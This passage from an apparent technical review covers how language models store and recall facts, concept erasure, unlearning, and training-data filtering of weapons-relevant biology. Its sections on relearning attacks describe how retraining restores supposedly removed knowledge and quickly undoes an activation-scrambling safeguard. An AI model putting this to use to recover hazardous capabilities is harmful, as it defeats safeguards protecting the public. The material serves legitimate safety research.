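Comparing the edit with random ones of the same size might not expose this, because in a model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would rarely change *h₂* by much. Directions from averages are safer, because the difference between the average red and green activations here is (2, 0), and adding it leaves the answer at "green". Patching in (1, 0) from an ordinary red photograph also has no effect. A direction that reads a concept well may differ from the one the model uses. In the taxi model, Beckmann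 and colleagues found that directions from averages teleported the taxi in 93% of cases, whereas directions from a trained probe did so in at most 59%.

The size of the edit also matters, because a very large one can push the activations far outside their normal range, where the later layers' response is weak evidence about ordinary errors. This calls for caution about the Karpathy result. The impossible Othello boards are also outside the normal range, but the network's moves followed the rules of the game, and an accidental side effect would be unlikely to produce such moves.

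As a further check, Beckmann and colleagues caused the error as well as correcting it. In rides where the model represented the position correctly, they weakened the true signal and added noise, and the model began to make illegal moves. The same weakening and noise occur in the model's ordinary errors, without any editing.

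## What questioning a model shows about facts it stores but cannot recall

Questioning a model requires only its answers, whereas probes, sparse autoencoders and edits require access to its activations, which outsiders rarely have for the strongest models. Questioning also suits gaps in what a model can recall. A photograph shows the colour of a traffic light, but the model has to recall from its weights the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A fact stored there may leave no trace in the activations unless the question elicits it.

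A model that cannot answer "Which band first played at the Boardwalk club?" may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it in a form that this question does not retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models to find out which is more common.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Their benchmark has 2,150 facts, each from a Wikipedia passage. One passage reports that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two kinds of prompt test this fact:

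- Encoding prompts imitate the text a model saw in training. One is the passage itself, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson". The other is the same passage ending in a question about the bassist's name.
- Knowledge questions leave out the passage. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, and two "reverse" questions give his name and ask for the band. Each pair has a formal and a casual wording.

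Each model answered every prompt eight times. A prompt's score is the fraction of its answers that were correct, leaving out answers too vague to grade. A model *encodes* a fact if at least one of the two encoding prompts scores above 0.5, and *knows* it if all four knowledge questions score above 0.5.

The models answered the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, meaning text that a model writes before its answer. They answered the encoding prompts only without it, so that they could not work out a missing fact step by step. The results sort every fact into one of five profiles (figures are percentages of facts):

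| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

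The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, though, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, Gemini recalled 58% of the facts it had encoded but missed, and GPT-5 recalled 64%. Across all the models trained to think before answering, this share ranged from 40% to 65%.

In the Gemma family, increasing model size from 1 to 27 billion parameters raised the share of encoded facts from 14% to 76%, but it also raised recall failures from 13% to 32%. A larger model stores more facts, and more of its errors involve facts it has stored.

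### Rare facts and reversed questions

Studies from 2023 found that language models do badly on obscure facts, and researchers usually concluded that the models had not stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. When answering without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. This model's difficulty with rare facts is therefore mostly in recalling them.

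The older explanation may still have been right for older models. The gap in encoding was much larger in the smaller Gemma models. Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often a fact appeared in training. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page is a fairly prominent source.

Models have a similar problem with reversed questions. Earlier work showed that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question whose answer is A. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. But when the questions offered four possible answers, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but cannot always recall it.

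I find this less convincing than the result on rare facts, because a multiple-choice question can give away its answer.

 

The reverse question about Love and Money includes "Friends Again" as a wrong option, although the question identifies it as the band the founders had left. The encoding prompts do not help here either, because a model never has to produce the subject of a fact to answer them.

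### Testing the test

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two encoding prompts, but it must pass all four knowledge questions to know the fact. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any prompt, independently of the others. It would pass at least one encoding prompt with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and all four knowledge questions with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. The model would seem to encode almost every fact and fail to recall a third of them, even though every prompt was equally hard. Real prompts about the same fact are not independent, so this example overstates the effect, but the strict definition of knowing clearly matters. If GPT-5 had to answer only the direct questions, the share of encoded facts that it failed to recall would fall from about 35% to 17%.

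The encoding rate also depends on which facts are tested. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and the benchmark's filters used web searches to discard any question without a single clear answer. A rate of 95% on such facts is therefore little evidence of how much a model encodes from specialist literature or private documents. GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, encoded only 92% of the benchmark's facts.

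An encoding failure doesn't prove that a fact is absent, because another prompt might have worked. When allowed to think, the models trained to do so recovered up to about a fifth of the facts that had failed both encoding prompts. They may have inferred those facts from others, or they may have stored them and the encoding prompts missed them. Because nobody knows exactly what these models stored, models deliberately trained without material on a subject are a useful check.

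The encoding rate can also be too high, since a model may guess the end of a passage from the hundred or so words before it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the passages they kept, so most are not easy to guess. But larger models are better at guessing. Running the same test on passages about events after a model's training would show roughly how many endings it can guess.

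### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps a model recall facts such as where a band first played, which is odd because this takes no chain of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so the model seems to use the extra computation even when the words carry no information. On the first set, repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

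Real thinking worked better than the filler. The thinking often mentioned related facts, so the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking. But thinking that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

Reasoning models do not necessarily use thinking well by default when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly telling them to think step by step improved their recall, and that further training can teach them to recall better. A test with thinking turned on can therefore still miss facts that a model stores.

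### Ignorance and error

Researchers call a model's false statements hallucinations. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) distinguished hallucinations caused by ignorance from those a model makes despite knowing the answer. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each question six times. They took the model's top choice once and sampled the other five answers at random. They counted six wrong answers as ignorance and six right answers as knowledge, then asked the questions the model knew again with a different introduction.

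Between 4% and 24% of the known answers became wrong. The highest rates came from prompts that contained false answers to other questions, but harmless changes to the prompt also caused errors. Llama 3.1 correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate.

Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. Some of this difference comes from how the questions were selected. The known questions are ones that the model answers correctly with one prompt and wrongly with another, so a third prompt has a good chance of producing the right answer.

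Steering gives somewhat better evidence, because it changes the activations without supplying any facts. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), steering towards the average activations of correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors labelled as ignorance. The fixes in the second group suggest that the models had stored some of the answers they were labelled as lacking, although a few may be lucky guesses.

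A model's output probabilities can show that it nearly gave the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model split about half its probability among "Saint", "St" and "C", which could all begin that name. The most likely single token was "Mos", with 31%, so the model began a wrong answer.

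In 16% to 47% of their wrong answers, nine Qwen and Llama models gave a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer, and the share rose with model size. These figures probably overstate what the models knew, because in about 80% of these cases the model began correctly and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model had stored "Adam Smith" as the answer. The remaining cases, in which the first token was also wrong, made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

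### Right answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with what a probe can extract from their activations. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. To measure knowledge, they paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and computed the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

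The score could come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating an answer or of calling it true, or from a linear probe on the model's activations as it read the question and a proposed answer. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with a name similar to a BMW engine's. Each of two correct answers was paired with each of four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs using generation probabilities, in five using the model's own true-or-false judgements, and in all eight using the probe.

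On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, so by the probe's measure the model encoded the answer but did not use it.

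But the probe only had to recognise a right answer when given one, and it may have used a shortcut. If a model's wrong answers include invented authors, for example, a probe could favour the right answer because it names a real writer.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, only partly confirmed earlier findings about truth in activations, and found that they carried over poorly to text the models had generated. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling a learned association, which may be false. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its question in its subtitle, "Mostly Not". Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt might bring out the hidden answers.

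### What a thousand failures rule out

If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly on each try, *n* independent tries all fail with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that probability equal to 0.05:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For large *n* this is close to *3/n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Random tries, all wrong | Upper limit on the success rate |
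|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The five random samples behind a label of "ignorance" therefore rule out very little on their own. A thousand failures are much stronger evidence, but they still allow a success rate as high as 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 right answers if a million people asked the question. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million failed tries.

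The limit also applies only to the exact prompt and sampling settings the researcher used. Repeating that prompt cannot show how the model would answer a different one.

### Words that a model recognises but cannot name

Giving a model the first letter of a word can let it produce a word it otherwise fails to recall. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models definitions and asked for the word each one defined. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". It picked "unilateralism" from four options regardless of their order. When told that the word began with "u", it produced the word in 20 out of 20 tries. With no letter or a wrong one, it produced the word in 0 out of 20.

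The dataset has 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. The models failed 21 times in a row on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. Among the failures with a clear result on the multiple-choice test, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words was about 11 to 1 for English and about 5 to 1 for Chinese.

Recognition alone is weak evidence, because a model can choose whichever option best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with another that roughly fitted, the models chose the substitute 28% to 41% of the time. The main test therefore asked the models to produce the word:

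| Prompt after 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, 20 more tries | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| With the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| With a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The top row shows the effect of the sampling limit. One in nine of the English words that the models had failed to produce in 21 tries appeared within the next 20. Giving the letter helped far more, but it may have narrowed a search through words that fit the definition rather than revived a specific memory. In English, the models still preferred the right word to alternatives that fit equally well, but that comparison used only 44 items, and the Chinese comparison showed no difference. Under either explanation, the models had the word in their vocabulary and could connect it to the definition.

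On 300 items outside vocabulary, including arithmetic, the same kind of hint recovered only 2%, compared with 63% for English words. The naming results may therefore be weak evidence about facts such as where Oasis first played.

Asking the models whether a word was on the tip of their tongue or unknown to them did not help, because they were about equally likely to give the first answer for words they recognised and words they did not (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no difference). The confidence they stated before trying to name a word also barely predicted failure, which fits with the "known name" signal that misfired in Claude. The variety among a model's 20 sampled answers predicted failure better, and an outsider can measure it by questioning alone. But it did not reliably predict whether the model would recognise the word it had failed to name.

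## Experiments that remove a concept or withhold it from training

Researchers who probe, edit or question an ordinary model never know for certain what it lacks, so they cannot tell how often their method gives a wrong answer. To get around this, they can create a gap themselves by erasing a concept from a model's activations, trying to remove knowledge from a trained model's weights, or training a new model on text with the subject removed.

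### When no linear reader beats a constant guess

Erasing colour from a model's activations for traffic lights means changing them so that a stated class of readers can no longer tell red from green. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when this succeeds against linear readers. From an activation *x*, a linear reader computes scores *b + Ax*, one for each value of the concept. No linear reader can beat the best constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value:

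*E[X | Z = i] = E[X]* for every *i*

Beating a guess here means getting a lower average penalty. The penalty can be any convex function of the scores (one whose graph never bends downwards), such as the logarithmic penalty used to define usable information.

One half of the proof takes three steps:

1. Consider all the red lights. Because the penalty is convex, its average over them is at least the penalty for their average scores. This is Jensen's inequality.
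2. The reader is linear, so its average scores are the scores of the average activation, *b + A·E[X | red]*.
3. If red and green lights have the same average activation, these scores equal *b + A·E[X]* for both colours. They don't depend on the photograph, so a constant guess does at least as well as the reader.

In symbols, with *L* for the penalty:

*E[L(b + AX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + A·E[X|Z], Z)] = E[L(b + A·E[X], Z)]*

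The other half starts from the best constant guess, which gives each value *i* its true frequency *pᵢ*. Under the logarithmic penalty, the slope of the average penalty with respect to the weights for value *i* is *pᵢ(E[X] − E[X | Z = i])*. If the average of *X* for some value differs from the overall average, the slope is not zero, so a small change to the weights lowers the average penalty.

An eraser for linear readers therefore only has to make the averages equal. Among all edits that consist of a linear map and a constant, Belrose and colleagues found the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

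*r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])*

The formula subtracts the average activation from *x*. *W* then rescales the difference so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. The result is the part of the activation that a linear reader could use, and the formula subtracts it from *x*.

The rescaling helps preserve other information. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is the colour (1 for red, −1 for green) plus the brightness of the photograph, and the second is the brightness alone, which varies around zero independently of the colour. Setting the first number to zero would make the averages for red and green equal, but it would discard a copy of the brightness. The formula estimates the colour as the first number minus the second and subtracts only that estimate from the first, so both numbers now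 equal the brightness.

### A certificate that the exclusive-or passes

This guarantee can hold even when the concept is fully recoverable, as in the exclusive-or case, where the concept is whether two bits *a* and *b* differ. The matching pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), have the same average as the differing pairs, (0,1) and (1,0), which is (0.5, 0.5). The condition therefore already holds, so *P* is zero and the formula leaves every activation unchanged. A reader that can multiply the two numbers still recovers the concept every time.

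The model's own output layer may recover a concept after linear erasure. Some researchers had argued that it could not, because it computes linear scores, but *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a counterexample. Once the four exclusive-or points are shifted so that each lies in its own quarter of the plane, an output layer with four possible answers can assign one to each quarter. The answer with the highest score then reveals the quarter, and therefore the concept. Under certain assumptions, a classifier with only two answers cannot leak the concept in this way, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

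The layers in between are nonlinear, so they could compute the product *ab* themselves. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer in turn when they test whether a language model relies on it. At each layer, this removes any information about the concept that has become linearly readable, though the concept could still pass through in nonlinear form.

### Erasure against every reader

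To defeat every possible reader, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of activations the same for each value of the concept, not just the average. The mutual information *I(R′;Z)* between the erased activations *R′* and the concept is then zero. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows how much other information can survive:

*I(R′;R) ≤ H(R|Z)*

Suppose a model has eight equally likely activations, four for red lights and four for green. The activations carry three bits of information, one of which is the colour, so an eraser that removes all information about colour can keep at most two. It can reach this limit by pairing each red activation with a green one and replacing both with the same new activation, which loses only the colour bit. If some red activations were more common than their green partners, simple pairing would leave some information about colour,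 because some of the new activations would come from red lights more often than from green.

Practical methods have to find such a match among thousands of dimensions with a limited number of examples. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) choose directions to discard so that the remaining activations have similar distributions for every value of the concept. Discarding more directions erases the concept more thoroughly but also loses more of the other information. A common test is to erase gender from a model's activations for short biographies, then check whether a new classifier can still identify the person's profession. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) showed that earlier nonlinear methods left gender partly readable within each profession, and proposed a method that removes it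 gradually.

How much other information is lost when a concept is erased depends heavily on the erasure method. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared methods for erasing gender from BERT's activations, at a point where a nonlinear classifier identified gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance. After erasure with their own method, professions could still be identified from among 28 options with 74% accuracy. With Akbari and colleagues' method, profession accuracy was 56%, or 61% when the method also used the profession labels. A large loss of other information may therefore come from a poor erasure method rather than a deep link between that information and the erased concept.

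Simai and colleagues train one network to erase gender from an activation and another to rebuild the original from the erased activation and the person's gender. They prove that the erased activation contains everything except gender if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased activation is independent of gender, assuming that everything else in the original is unrelated to gender. Real biographies violate this assumption wherever a profession has more men than women, but small violations did little harm in a simulation.

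#### Erasing a concept that is tied to another

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a much stronger link in chest X-rays. Among images that show a chest tube, 88% also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. A hospital might want to share activations that reveal the collapsed lung but not the tube. If erasure makes the activations independent of the tube, they must either lose the diagnosis or encode it differently for patients with and without tubes. In the second case, anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the difference to detect the tube.

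The exclusive-or is the clearest example. Suppose the diagnosis and the tube were independent fair bits, and the erased activation recorded only whether they differed. The activation alone would give no information about the tube, but combined with the diagnosis it would determine the tube exactly. Perfect erasure therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept is unrecoverable when other information is available. Later layers of a model often have such information because they also receive activations from other tokens.

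He and colleagues found the same kind of leak in practice. After linear erasure, an attack that used only the activations was worse at finding chest tubes than guessing from the diagnosis, so the erasure would usually be judged successful. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still revealed who had a tube.

#### New data

The guarantee for linear erasure also holds only on the examples used to fit the eraser. Researchers estimate the averages from a sample, so the averages in new data differ slightly. For a strong concept, the remaining squared difference between the averages is proportional to *d/n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of examples (He and colleagues measure it after rescaling). A linear probe trained on the fitting data performs at chance by construction, so researchers have to test the eraser on new examples. If those come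 from a different source, such as another city's traffic lights, the averages may differ by much more than the formula predicts.

Nonlinear erasure has weaker support on this point. The proof by Simai and colleagues applies to the full population and perfect training. They use tests on held-out data to show that a particular eraser came close to this ideal, but those tests cover only the readers they tried.

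### Knowledge that comes back

Erasure changes a model's activations but not its weights, where the model stores facts. Unlearning methods try to remove facts from the weights, usually by training the model further to make it worse on unwanted material while keeping it good at everything else. The model then fails questions about that material, but the earlier evidence on recall failures gives good reason to doubt that the facts are gone.

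*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict definition of removal. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should differ only by chance from those of a model that went through the same process in a world where it was founded in 1949. Formally, *I(U(θ);Y) = 0*, where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the original weights and *U* the unlearning method.

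Nobody can compute this for a large model, so researchers often retrain the model on the facts it was supposed to forget and measure how quickly it relearns them. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining on a fact teaches the model that fact again, and that there is no reliable baseline for how fast a model would learn the fact if it had really forgotten it.

They split the facts, such as the years of events, into two groups, so that knowing one group is almost no help in guessing the other. After unlearning both groups, they retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. If the model could then give years it had not been retrained on, those years must still have been in the weights. They used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing, and compared the result with the original model after the same retraining.

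The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, another trains it on wrong answers, and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disrupts the activations that the unwanted text produces. For facts from the model's original training, every method left at least 88% of the accuracy recoverable. Even when RMU's strength was increased until the model had lost most of its other abilities too, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material.

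#### Two useful controls

Deeb and Roger also used invented people with random birth years, which no model could have learned elsewhere. A model that had never seen them provides a baseline for ignorance, scoring at most 31.2% after retraining on the other people, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

For models that had learned the birthdays in extra training and then unlearned them, two of the three methods gave recovery rates below 35%. These two methods may have removed nearly everything, because even a model that guesses has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scored 90%, the never-taught model's 31.2% would count as a recovery rate of 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are easier to undo, and warn that tests on such facts make unlearning look more effective than it is.

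The other control hid the birthdays on purpose. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of these brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts. It could miss them if each fact were hidden in a different way, because retraining on some would then not restore the others.

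#### Later unlearning methods

Newer methods do better, but neither of these papers shows complete removal. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on pairs of models that had forgotten equally well, and found that an improved method left less to recover. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds the missing baseline, a model retrained without the unwanted facts. Its method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but less than retraining without the facts.

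A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has broken it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), versions of Llama 3.1 8B that still worked normally after unlearning with RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Other versions regained little, but their behaviour had collapsed on all subjects. Someone who measured only recovery would have concluded that unlearning had worked best on the broken models.

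Other studies suggest that unlearning often suppresses a whole group of facts through a shared mechanism. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), models in which the forgotten knowledge remained more accessible tended to need fewer training steps to recover it (a rank correlation of −0.70), but the accessibility measure did not predict which facts would return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on text with a similar sentence structure revives forgotten material more than training on text about the same topic. This result fits better with the training restoring a way of answering than with it supplying the facts.

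### Models that never learned the subject

The surest way to make a model ignorant of a subject is to keep that subject out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on all the text, and others on a version that excluded documents containing at least two terms from a list. This strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version, used only for the final stage, kept documents with those terms if a classifier labeled them harmless.

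A model can do well on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. When answers were scored this way, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models showed no loss in general abilities.

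The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught the models nothing about the subject, quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous topics, because the knowledge was still in that model's weights. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because they had no such knowledge to recover.

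#### With the facts in the prompt

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had therefore removed stored facts but not the ability to read and reason about the subject. A filtered model connected to a search engine might find the facts itself. Adding the activation-scrambling safeguard stopped the models from using the information in the prompt, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a prompt that contained the answer.

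These models probably have no blind spot for the whole subject under the definitions used for the traffic light. They can answer questions about a passage on an unfamiliar virus, so they must form some usable representation of the virus while reading.

#### Filtering single tokens

Short mentions of a subject often appear in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either replacing each medical token with a placeholder or leaving it in the text without training the model to predict it.

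With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents instead reduced that factor to about 30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but normally on subjects outside biology and medicine. To catch up with an ordinary model on medical text, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining as a model treated with RMU.

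Rathi and Radford also trained linear probes on these models. The probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as they did in an ordinary model, and the small gap shrank as the models grew. But the probes did poorly at separating neurology text from infectious disease text. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they haven't. The probes may also succeed partly by recognising individual words, and a comparison with an untrained network would show whether they do.

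A probe for "medicine" would therefore succeed even in a model that knows almost no medicine. Only probes for finer distinctions within the subject would show what is missing. The coarse signal is still useful for teaching a model to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, models that had been trained on placeholders refused these questions twice as often as an ordinary model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

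#### Suppression during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed in retraining before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

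| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression reduced performance on general text only slightly, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest to 20 in the largest.

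The top row does not necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their models resisted 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. A model can probably improve at that quickly by learning the vocabulary and style of research papers, long before it learns much medicine. The filters and subjects also differed.

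### What relearning speed can show

Researchers often reason that if a model regains an ability after very little training, it must have had the ability all along. This argument is strong when the training could not have taught the ability. Deeb and Roger's retraining supplied no information about the test facts, and retraining on Wikipedia supplied none about dangerous biology, so whatever the models recovered must already have been in their weights.

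Quick learning is much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge when the training material covers the same subject matter as the test. A capable model may quickly learn something it never knew, because it already knows most of what the new material builds on. A model that understands biology, statistics and scientific English needs only a few papers to start predicting medical ones. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, compared with roughly 20 billion in its original training. An observer who didn't know the model's history could easily conclude that someone had hidden its medical knowledge. The problem should get worse as models improve, since better models generally learn new material from fewer examples.

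A higher test score does not prove that a model has learned the facts filtered out of its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores on dangerous biology often rose. They suspect that the false text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions because it resembled real biology.

Slow relearning doesn't prove absence either. The suppressed model needed 20 times as much retraining in medicine as the filtered one, even though it had processed far more medical text during training. Relearning speed measures how far a model's weights are from a state that performs well, and suppression, damage or missing knowledge can all increase that distance.

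Deeb and Roger's split avoids most of these difficulties for separate facts such as birthdays. It does not work for a broad skill such as programming, because learning one part of the skill helps with the rest. For a broad skill, the best comparison is a model of the same size and design, trained on the same text with the subject removed. If both models learn the subject at the same rate, the speed gives no evidence that the unlearned model kept anything. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it probably kept something. But such a comparison model costs about as much to train as the original, which is presumably why the filtered models here have at most 6.9 billion parameters.

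## Certifying absence and interpreting a silent monitor

People who rely on an AI model sometimes want an assurance that it lacks something, such as the knowledge to make a weapon or any way of telling men from women. A claim like "The model has no representation of gender" is too vague to test. The result of a search depends on the layer and the probe, so whoever gives the assurance has to specify which layers were searched, with which probes, and how much the search could have missed.

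### What a certificate has to state

Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applications, and its software strips names and pronouns from each CV first. A regulator wants to know whether the model can still tell women's CVs from men's. A certificate that it can't might read like this (the model and the figures are invented):

- Model: version 2.1 of the scoring model, at full precision.
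- Concept: whether the applicant ticked "female" or "male" on the application form.
- Inputs: English CVs sent to this company between January and June 2026, half from women and half from men.
- Layers: the activations at the last token of the CV, after each of the model's 32 layers.
- Readers: one linear probe and one probe with a hidden layer of 512 units at each layer, all trained on 40,000 CVs.
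- Tolerance: every probe is right about fewer than 55% of new CVs, where guessing would get 50%.
- Confidence: 95%. If any probe's true accuracy were 55% or more, the model would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

Anything outside these lines is uncertified. If the model computes its score at the last token, that is a sensible place to test, but the model may also represent gender at the words "women's football club", and another use of the same model could use that representation. The certificate also doesn't show that the scores are fair. If women's CVs mention career breaks more often, the model can mark women down by penalizing those breaks, without representing gender.

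Different kinds of evidence can fill in different parts of a certificate:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing inputs after preprocessing | A tolerance of exactly zero, for every layer and reader | Every pair of inputs that nobody compared |
| Linear erasure | A tolerance of zero for all linear readers, on the data used to fit the eraser | Nonlinear readers and new data |
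| Probes | A measured tolerance for particular probes and layers | Stronger readers and other layers |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts may be worth testing | Absence, since Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs |
| Edits | Whether answers depend on a state that a probe has found | Concepts that no probe has found |
| Questioning | An upper limit on how often one prompt gets the answer | Other prompts, and the activations |
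| Filtered pretraining | A reason to expect no stored facts at any layer | Facts that got past the filter or arrive in the prompt |

Comparing inputs gives the strongest result but is little help to the regulator. It can show that two CVs become identical once the software removes the names "Anna" and "Adam". Real CVs from a woman and a man differ in many other ways, so the company has to rely mostly on probes.

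### Why a sample can show "small" but never "zero"

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for certifying absence. Its null hypothesis is that the probe is guessing, and a small enough test will nearly always fail to reject it. In *equivalence testing*, the researcher instead chooses the smallest effect that would matter, here 55% accuracy, and assumes that the probe is at least that accurate. The researcher certifies absence only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption.

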